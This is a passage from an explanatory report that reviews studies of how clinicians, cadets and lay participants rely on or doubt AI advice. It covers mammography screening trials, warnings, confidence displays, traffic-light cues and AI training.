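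Doing better than a physician without AI means little if the AI alone would do just as well. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a trial in which Everett and colleagues tried to make collaboration easier. The clinician and the AI each assessed a case, and the AI then wrote a comparison of their conclusions. Clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using ordinary references. Neither result differed significantly from the accuracy of the AI working alone. The clinicians closed the gap that Goh and colleagues found but did not clearly add anything to the AI's answers.

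One trial from August 2026 counted how much good advice physicians turn down. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) used the two shares that Schemmer and colleagues proposed. Physicians who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer 64.3% of the time, so they missed more than a third of the chances it gave them to correct a mistake. Physicians who were right resisted its wrong answers 64.6% of the time. Both figures depended heavily on whether the AI's answer came with a supporting citation:

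| AI's answer | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| With a supporting citation | 77% | 35% |
| Without one | 34% | 92% |

The physicians were much more skeptical of AI answers without citations. In the table, they made 57 fewer errors with uncited answers than with cited ones per 100 disagreements in which the AI was wrong, but 43 more per 100 in which it was right. At those rates, the greater skepticism improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than 43% of disagreements. Answers with and without citations may also have differed in other ways, so these figures are better as an illustration of the trade-off than as a measure of the effect of doubt.

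Advice also does no good if nobody looks at it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week trial of an AI system, SHAKED, in a busy emergency department. The trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, one of which had the system. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, yet doctors went from using the system in 68% of their cases to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift, so after four hours the odds were only about a quarter of what they had been at the start of the shift.

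This looks more like a workload problem than distrust, since the doctors kept using the system for harder questions, especially radiology consultations. It is also unclear what patients lost. Their average stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and the researchers detected no adverse events. But if doctors abandon an accurate tool because it takes too long to open, an extra step meant to make them check its advice more carefully could drive them away sooner.

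### A case where following the AI helped

Swedish breast cancer screening shows what AI advice can achieve when a health system builds it into the routine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results of a randomized trial with 105,934 women. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI first scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

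Breast cancer screening with the AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under the standard procedure. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

The benefit to patients is harder to judge. Lund University reports that 82 cancers came to light between screenings in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, those counts imply that screening found roughly 340 cancers with the AI and 260 without it. Screening with the AI found about 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterward, which suggests that many of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Those cancers might have become dangerous later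 or not at all.

Even so, the trial counts against doubting all AI advice equally. Radiologists accepted one reading instead of two when the AI gave a low risk score, and screening caught more cancer with less work. Calling in a second reader for every low score would have undone that reduction in work. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so it can't show how much the risk scores and the marks each contributed to the improvement, or how often a radiologist was right to ignore a mark.

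Other screening programs have kept the AI's judgment separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This keeps the checks independent but saves less of the radiologists' time.

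### When is it right to overrule the AI?

Defenders of doubt can accept these results and still point out that an average does not settle an individual case. An AI that is right 90% of the time may be wrong about a particular patient, and the doctor may know why. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the AI did not have. Meehl's exception applies here, and so does his colleagues' warning about it. A doctor who can name a decisive fact that the AI lacked has a good reason to overrule it. Without such a fact, the average is usually the best guide available, and a doctor who overrules the AI on a general suspicion will probably do worse.

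A second objection is that tests may overstate the AI's ability, because written cases contain information that somebody has already gathered and judged relevant. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports on a study of models including GPT-5 and Grok 4. With complete data, all of the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But early in a case, when a doctor has to list the plausible explanations and decide what to rule out, the models failed to produce an appropriate list more than 80% of the time.

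That is a good reason not to apply a test score to a different stage of care, but it doesn't show that doctors do better at that stage. Brodeur and colleagues (2026), whose study M3 Global Research describes, gave o1-preview, a language model from 2024, the records of 76 patients at a Boston emergency department. At triage, when information was scarcest, the model gave the correct diagnosis or something very close in 67% of cases, according to MedBound Times' *AI in the Emergency Department*. The two doctors it was compared with did so in 50% and 55%. An AI can make many mistakes and still be more accurate than the alternative. But the model worked from notes, so someone still had to examine the patient and write down what mattered.

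The strongest defense of deliberate skepticism is that checking advice is different from rejecting it. The research on formulas shows that experts do badly when they replace a formula's answer with their own, but it doesn't show that they should stop checking the answer. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI rated safe. Still, each check is also an opportunity to overrule correct advice, and in one experiment telling people to be skeptical lowered their accuracy. A check therefore needs to specify what finding would justify a different decision, as a rule about kidney failure does, rather than just tell people to be careful.

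People can also contribute without having the final say. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI systems, because people and AI made different mistakes that tended to cancel out. So people's judgments can contain useful information even when those people are poor at deciding whether to follow the AI.

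### As AI overtakes human experts

These replies lose some of their force as AI improves. The previous calculations paired an 85%-accurate AI with a person who was right 72% of the time and made unrelated errors. Varying the AI's accuracy shows how quickly the case for overruling it weakens:

| AI accuracy | Only the AI is right (of 100 cases) | Only the person is right (of 100 cases) | How selective the person must be to beat the AI alone |
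|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 20 | 20 | More than 1 time |
| 85% | 24 | 11 | More than 2.2 times |
| 95% | 27 | 4 | More than 7 times |
| 99% | 28 | 1 | More than 38 times |

The last column shows how many times more likely the person must be to overrule wrong advice than right advice. In the August 2026 trial, physicians overruled wrong advice 65% of the time and right advice 36% of the time, a ratio of 1.8. That ratio would be high enough to improve on an AI no more accurate than the physicians, but too low to improve on one that is 85% accurate. The required ratio also changes if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

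AI has already outperformed many doctors on written diagnostic cases. epocrates reports that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. epocrates treats radiology as an exception because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. That exception may be narrowing. In a screening trial covered by *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI alone detected about 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

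A better AI may also leave fewer relevant facts for people to find that it doesn't already have. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study had an advantage because they could read the clinical history, while the classifier saw only the X-ray. A language model can read the history too, but it still lacks facts that nobody has recorded, such as a catheter that a nurse notices at the bedside or a patient's fear of a particular treatment. When an AI is very accurate, people will usually do more good by looking for those facts than by judging the same evidence again. If they find one, they can often give it to the AI and see whether its recommendation changes before deciding whether to overrule it.

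## Do warnings and accuracy figures help people doubt the right advice?

The easiest way to make people doubt an AI is to tell them it can be wrong. A hospital can put a warning on the screen without changing the AI or how staff work. But the warning helps only if it leads people to reject more wrong advice without rejecting too much right advice. Two pairs of psychologists tested this. One pair concluded that a call for skepticism did no good, and the other that warnings protect people from an AI's biases, but neither result is as strong as it first appears.

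### An instruction to stay skeptical

Peters and Scharlau ran four experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted colored shapes into two types, using rules they had to work out from examples. Others judged whether pictures were real photographs or AI-generated. Everyone judged 216 images alone and then, in a later session, judged them again with labels that supposedly came from an AI. The labels were about 90% accurate at first, then dropped in steps to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%.

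Before the second session, the researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. They told one group simply to use its advice. They told the other group that some errors could be obvious to people, that human intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

To compare the groups, Peters and Scharlau used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Someone who calls every picture a fake will catch all the fakes but can't tell fakes from photographs. The measure of this ability is called d′ ("d-prime"):

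d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of photographs called fake)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means the person is guessing. Someone who doesn't favor either answer gets about 69% of images right with a d′ of 1 and about 84% with a d′ of 2. The participants' average d′ rose from 0.95 without the AI to 1.83 with it, or from roughly 68% to 82% right.

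Peters and Scharlau then calculated this change separately for right and wrong advice. People who relied on the advice appropriately would show a gain when it was right and no loss when it was wrong.

| | Told to stay skeptical | Told to use the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in d′ overall | +0.85 | +0.89 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was right | +1.4 | +1.5 |
| Change in d′ when the advice was wrong | −0.64 | −0.68 |
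| Switched to right advice | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Resisted wrong advice | 65.7% | 65.2% |

The overall gains are too close to tell apart. The only clear difference is that the skeptical group benefited less from right advice, by about 0.13 in d′. For a typical participant, that means roughly one more mistake per 100 correctly labeled images. The skeptical group may also have lost slightly less from wrong advice, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

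Across the four experiments, telling people to be skeptical had almost no effect on performance, and the direction of the effect varied. Skepticism seemed to help people who sorted shapes in the laboratory and to hurt people who sorted the same kind of shapes online, and it made no clear difference with the pictures. TRR 318, the research center at Paderborn University that announced the study, reported that calls for skepticism tend to make performance worse, which is a less accurate summary of these results.

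It is also unclear how the bad advice affected trust. According to the paper's results section and the center's announcement, trust fell and distrust rose when the labels became much less accurate, and neither recovered when the labels improved. The abstract reports the reverse, and the signs of the published regression estimates fit the abstract. Performance is easier to interpret. Participants did as well with the AI after the bad stretch as before it, which suggests they used its advice in much the same way.

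### Warnings about a biased AI

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) reused their earlier tissue-sample task, in which an AI mislabels ten of 60 samples. All ten have the same mixture of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither figure. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. The table shows how often participants made errors on the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

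| Experiment | What people read | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people online) | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people online) | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

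Vicente and Matute conclude from the first experiment that an error rate makes people more careful than an accuracy rate does. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better only than the group with no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Earlier studies that Vicente and Matute cite disagree on whether the wording matters. Kim and Song found that any performance figure, however worded, made people less willing to accept an AI's advice, while Lacson and colleagues found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid.

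The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. Students who had read no figure estimated its error rate at 22% on average, which was closer than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed its wrong advice the most. They had a fairly good idea of how often the AI failed but did not use it when judging individual samples.

In the second experiment, the general warning cut errors by almost half while the AI was on and by half after the researchers removed the AI. The same warning had a much weaker effect in the third experiment. With the AI on, warned participants got 32% of these samples wrong, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people who never had the AI.

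After the AI was removed, the gap between warned and unwarned participants was larger, at 15% against 24%, but still not statistically significant. Vicente and Matute emphasize that the warned group no longer differed significantly from the people who had worked alone, while the unwarned group did. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the warning had an effect, because the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Across the three experiments, there is moderately good evidence that a warning reduces how much of an AI's bias people carry over into later work, but mixed evidence that it protects them while the wrong advice is on the screen.

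The warnings also had little effect on how people classified ambiguous samples. After removing the AI, the researchers showed participants samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the first two experiments, warned participants were about as likely as the others to classify these samples in the direction of the AI's bias.

### Why the results differ

Vicente and Matute compared people who had read a warning with people who had not, but Peters and Scharlau told everyone that the AI could make errors. Their experiments therefore measured what a stronger call for skepticism adds to a mild warning. Both papers could be right if a first warning has some effect and a stronger one adds nothing.

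Doubting the AI was also much more likely to help in some tasks than in others. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, people working alone classified about 97% of the first 60 samples correctly, while the AI got 83% right. Someone that accurate would have disagreed with the AI on about 11 samples and been right on nearly 10 of them. In Peters and Scharlau's experiments, when the AI's label contradicted a participant's earlier answer, the label was right about two-thirds of the time. More doubt in those cases would lead to more errors unless people could tell which labels were wrong.

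That was difficult because Peters and Scharlau assigned the wrong labels at random, so participants could not learn which kinds of image to be wary of. Vicente and Matute's AI mislabeled the same kind of sample every time, and anyone who looked carefully could see that the label was wrong. A warning to look carefully can work when the error is visible in this way.

The intuition recommended in the skeptical instruction may also have been a poor guide. In the later study of visual attention by Peters and colleagues, wrong labels on similar shapes left participants with less spare attention, but there was no sign that this helped them judge the labels.

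Situations also differ in whether people find out when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted to how reliable a language model's advice was only when the researchers told them the true answers. This was surprising because two earlier studies of advice had found that people could adjust without such feedback. Participants may have sensed that the advice was poor, but not strongly enough to change what they did, like the students who estimated the AI's error rate well and followed its advice anyway. In life-and-death decisions, people often learn the truth late or never, so a warning has to work without feedback.

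None of the warnings in either paper told people which cases to doubt. "Stay skeptical" and "20% wrong" apply equally to every image, so they can change how often people follow the AI, but people still have to work out when to follow it. A general warning can also make people doubt the wrong system. Vicente and Matute cite a finding by Gaba and colleagues that people became less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

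### From an overall figure to the case at hand

The earlier example of 100 scans shows how a more specific figure could help. The AI was right on 24 of the 38 disagreements, so a radiologist who knows only its overall record does best by always following the AI, and will get 80 scans right.

Now suppose that 14 of the disagreements involve scans from an old machine, and the AI is right on only 4 of them. It is right on 20 of the other 24. A radiologist who knows this can ignore the AI on scans from the old machine and follow it on the rest. That gives 30 correct answers in the 38 disagreements and 86 out of 100 overall. The improvement comes from knowing where the AI is weak, not from reading scans better or being more skeptical in general.

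*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of information with 272 people. Participants read basic facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers also trained a second model to find groups of people for whom the AI tended to be right or wrong. This let some participants see how accurate the AI was for similar people, as well as its overall accuracy. All participants learned after each case whether their answer was right.

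| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Copying the AI every time would have scored 80%. Only the groups with information about the individual case beat that, by about one answer in 40 at most. They were also the only groups that did significantly better than people with no AI. Knowing the AI's overall accuracy made people more willing to follow it but barely improved their results.

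The case-specific figures helped people when they were accurate and misled them when they were not. With either figure, the odds that people would follow right advice roughly doubled compared with seeing the prediction alone. For wrong advice, Behzad and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half came with a low figure, which should have put people on their guard, and half with a misleadingly high one:

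| Information shown | Odds of following wrong advice, low figure | Odds of following wrong advice, high figure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's confidence | Down 39% | 2.8 times as high |
| Accuracy for similar people | Down 45% | 1.9 times as high |

Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, apply these results to medicine. They recommend telling doctors how a system performed on earlier cases like the current one, and say this is especially valuable when the AI is confident but wrong. The original data don't support that last claim. When the AI was confident but wrong, people who saw its accuracy for similar individuals followed its advice more often than people who saw only the prediction. The accuracy figure seemed to do less harm than a confidence score, but the difference was not significant. Showing accuracy on similar cases also didn't lead to better decisions overall than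 showing a confidence score.

The broader recommendation is still sensible. A hospital can check a system's accuracy for children, for patients on dialysis or for scans from a particular machine, and update those figures as results come in. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, found that telling people how an AI performs on particular groups of cases can improve their accuracy. Their 225 participants looked for fake reviews and classified satellite images and birds. Neither they nor Behzad and colleagues tested clinicians making medical decisions, so the size of the benefit in a hospital is unknown. Also, if a system has been used on only a dozen similar patients, its accuracy figure for that group can't be dependable.

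### When an AI expresses its own doubt

Chatbots usually express uncertainty in words rather than percentages. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied how people respond to such wording. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered alone and then saw advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right half the time and described itself as highly, moderately or slightly confident.

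On eight puzzles, the AI's wording expressed high confidence when it was right and low confidence when it was wrong. Its advice on those puzzles raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points. On seven puzzles where this pattern was reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could be due to chance. Most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it when right advice came with low confidence, and people were much more likely to abandon a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence.

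Expressions of doubt can therefore cause under-reliance as easily as they prevent over-reliance. A model that hedges every answer gives users no way to tell its weak answers from its strong ones, and one that hedges at the wrong moments is worse. Some of the 18-point difference may come from the puzzles, since every participant saw the same ones in the same wording and order. And because the AI was scripted, the experiment shows how people react to expressions of doubt but not how well a real language model's expressions of doubt match its errors.

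Showing people numerical probabilities involves the same trade-off. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solving visual puzzles recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its predicted probabilities, compared with 16.2% when they saw explanations written by a language model. But those who saw probabilities agreed with fewer of its right answers, 75.8% compared with 84.2%. The AI's answers raised people's accuracy from about 25% to between 54% and 61%, but there was no statistical evidence that the probabilities improved it further.

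### A traffic light for physicians

The most direct test of these ideas in medicine is a randomized trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. All the physicians had been trained to use AI, so the trial measured what an on-screen warning adds to training.

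One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a red, orange or green light rating each recommendation. The rating averaged the judgments of three language models. Reviewers who did not know each physician's group then scored the physicians' reasoning. The group that saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be very small or quite large.

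The trial can't show which cue was responsible, because every physician saw either both or neither. Separating their effects would require two more groups, one with only the accuracy figure and one with only the light. The light is more likely to be the cause, since it varied from case to case, while the accuracy figure was the same for flawed and sound recommendations. A similar figure barely helped in the income experiment. But the accuracy figure could have made physicians pay more attention to the light, in which case neither cue would work as well alone.

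The 7.6 points also combine reviewers' scores for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. A higher score therefore does not show how often physicians rejected flawed recommendations or whether they also rejected more sound ones. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so caution helped far more in the trial than it would with a reliable system in ordinary use.

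Using other AI models as a warning system is promising because it needs no human expert for each case, but it depends on the models making different mistakes. The registration lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the planned raters, and GPT-5.1 also produced the recommendations. That matters less in a trial with inserted errors, because GPT-5.1 can flag a mistake it did not make. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own reasoning, and all three models might miss the same errors. A green light would then be no more independent than the copied second check in the targeting example.

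The colors could also mislead someone about whether to act. Under the registered plan, the light turned red when the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, and green only at 100% confidence. If the test accuracy was 90% and the models were 80% confident in a diagnosis of cancer, the light would be red, even though an 80% chance of cancer is far more than a doctor needs to order another test. A red light is a reason to examine the recommendation more closely, not to reject it.

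### Do chatbot disclaimers work?

Most people encounter warnings about AI as small print stating that a chatbot can make mistakes. Peters and Scharlau point out that such disclaimers resemble their skeptical instruction, which had almost no effect on how people used advice. They describe two studies from 2024 that tested disclaimers more directly. Metzger and colleagues found that showing people a disclaimer about a chatbot's limitations before the conversation did not change their attitudes toward its answers. Bo and colleagues found that disclaimers reduced over-reliance among people learning with a language model.

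Peters and Scharlau suggest that timing may explain the difference, because the disclaimer in the second study stayed visible throughout the interaction. This is plausible, since people can forget a warning they read only at the start. But people may also stop noticing a message that never changes, and two studies with different tasks are not enough to settle the question. A permanent disclaimer is also the same for the chatbot's good and bad answers, so it doesn't help people tell which ones to doubt.

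### What the law asks developers to disclose

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's strengths and limitations, interpret its output correctly and override it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely on the system too much. Vicente and Matute note that the law doesn't define adequate oversight or specify the skills it requires.

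That leaves developers a lot of freedom in what they tell doctors. A developer might try to meet the requirement with an overall accuracy figure and a reminder that people tend to trust machines too much, but those forms of disclosure have the weakest evidence behind them. Doctors could make better use of error rates for particular groups of patients, displayed next to the recommendation and checked against the hospital's own results.

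## Can training teach people when to doubt?

Error rates help only people who know how to use them, so hospitals and armed forces also train their staff to work with AI. Some courses explain how AI works and where it tends to fail. Others let people practice with a system and tell them after each case whether its advice was right, or deliberately show them its mistakes. Any of these could make people doubt AI more, but it is harder to teach them which advice to doubt.

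### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Before their traffic-light trial, Qazi and colleagues tested how well AI-trained physicians resist bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in *NEJM AI*, describes this earlier trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their usual references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group could consult the unaltered recommendations. For the other, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

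Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The score covers all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases with flawed advice, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the score also covered reasoning and next steps, as in the traffic-light trial. But the errors also reduced the accuracy of the physicians' top diagnosis, which was 90.5% with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

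The course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice, but it may still have had some effect. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that every physician in the trial had taken the course, so nobody knows how untrained physicians would have done. If the same errors had lowered untrained physicians' scores by 28 points overall, the course would have halved the loss, whereas a 14-point drop would mean it had made no difference.

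To test whether training teaches physicians when to doubt AI advice, a study would need to give sound advice to one trained group and one untrained group, and flawed advice to another of each. Comparing the two groups that received sound advice would show whether the training had simply taught physicians to ignore the AI.

An earlier trial in Pakistan has the same limitation. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 AI-trained physicians scored an average of 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The physicians in the trial by Goh and colleagues, who had no such training, gained only about two points from GPT-4, but they scored 74% without AI and so had much less room to improve. The difference in gains therefore doesn't show that the training helped. The trained physicians in Pakistan also scored 11.5 points below the language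 model working alone.

Chiang and Yin (2022) gave members of the public short tutorials on machine learning and compared them with an untrained group. The tutorials led people who were good at the task to rely less on the AI in unfamiliar kinds of cases, where it was prone to fail, but made no difference to people who were bad at the task. This is plausible, because knowing that an AI may be wrong about an unusual case does little to help someone who can't judge the case.

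Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in 2010 that training can't prevent automation bias, and none of these newer results contradicts that. But a course can be worthwhile even if it doesn't prevent every error.

### West Point cadets

Military training might also make people more resistant to bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat.

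Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They practiced on five images and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten rounds that followed, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each plane. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the visible features.

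| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of all rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice (share of rounds with wrong advice, adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right AI advice, as the study counts it (share of all rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI, even though they were better at the task and so probably had more correct answers to give up.

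The last row is much less informative. Kahn and colleagues interpret it as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the row appears to include people who agreed with the AI from the start. With 702 people, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice. The analysis contains 1,592, so it can't have left out the rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. It would count someone as rejecting right advice if they identified a plane correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed. The study therefore can't show whether cadets were more or less willing than the public to accept a correction.

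Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove training made the difference. They didn't randomly assign people to West Point, which selects its own students. The cadets who took part were 72% men, compared with 43% of the public sample, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed the study. The researchers also surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

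Skill at the task is another possible explanation. The public did barely better than chance on the five practice images, and someone who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five images are a rough measure of skill, so skill may still have influenced the results. A better test would give the AI course to randomly chosen cadets first and compare them with classmates who had not yet taken it.

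The cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). Young members of the public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions. Paying attention to testing could not improve anyone's accuracy in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were right equally often. With real systems, it would usually be sensible. But even well-trained officers may not be able to act on such information if standard procedure leaves the automation in charge, as it did with Patriot missile batteries in 2003.

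### A little knowledge of AI

The members of the public in the West Point comparison came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used that survey to examine how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored each person's background in AI by combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

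Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If they are right, a short introductory course could make complete beginners more likely to follow an AI, because it would make them confident before they understood much.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The survey measured how often people switched, whether or not the advice was right, so the fall to 16% could mean better judgment or just more stubbornness. Few people scored near the top of the scale; three-quarters were below about 0.31 out of 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions fully correctly. People with a strong background in AI probably also differ from others in ways unrelated to their knowledge of it.

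The West Point study gives another reason for caution. Kahn and colleagues combined the cadets and the public and looked only at rounds with wrong advice. Being a cadet predicted whether a person followed that advice, but a background in AI did not detectably predict it. So the cadets may well have had an advantage that didn't come from learning about AI.

### Practice and exposure to failure

If lectures do too little, people might learn more from using the AI, though ordinary use can be a poor way to learn when to doubt it. Sánchez describes a sepsis alert that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Nurses and doctors see such alerts one patient at a time, and the screen doesn't show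 them which patients the system missed.

Practice is more useful when someone reveals the right answer, as in the experiment by Love and colleagues. For *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 medical students a classroom lecture on AI's limitations and then a case to diagnose, first alone and then with a chatbot. With the chatbot, 65 students became more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, but the students did not seem able to tell whether that influence had been good or bad. Hayden and colleagues recommend that teachers review such cases with students afterward, which seems sensible because students who had been misled would otherwise have no reason to suspect it.

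Trainers can go further by showing people the AI's failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial control task with help from an automated system that diagnosed faults. During training, one group heard that the system could be wrong, while the other saw it make mistakes. The group that saw mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, but still not all of it. Across the experiment, people who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

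This study is better evidence than the trial of AI-trained physicians in one respect, because it compared two kinds of training. It also measured checking directly, so the improvement can't be just a general reluctance to accept advice. But it had only 24 participants, and a control-room simulation is very different from a hospital ward.

Seeing an AI's failures can also lower trust without improving judgment. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) had people debug an AI by examining its performance before they used its advice. In an experiment with 234 people, the exercise made participants rely on the AI less, but not more appropriately. The researchers suspect this happened because people saw the AI's weaknesses too early, which would fit the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found.

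What people learn from an AI's failures probably depends on which ones the trainer shows them. In the earlier example, the AI did badly on scans from an old machine and well on the rest. A trainer who showed radiologists a random collection of its errors would teach them only that it makes mistakes, so they would discount all its advice equally. Grouping the errors by machine would teach them to look harder at scans from the old one. The trainer should also show the AI's successes on the other scans, so that radiologists don't overestimate how often it fails.

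The exercises should also cover errors of omission, for example by including a simulated patient who has sepsis but triggers no alert. The airplane experiment could not measure these errors because participants never had a chance to act on their own when the AI gave no advice.

### Planted test cases

Even good training may wear off if the AI then goes weeks without an obvious mistake. Airport security has a similar problem, because almost no bags contain a weapon. In a laboratory task modeled on baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did.

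Many airports deal with this through threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-rays of real bags. Once the screener has responded, the software reveals that the threat was fictitious and records whether the screener caught it. The planted threats give screeners more reason to search carefully and provide immediate feedback, which they seldom get from real bags.

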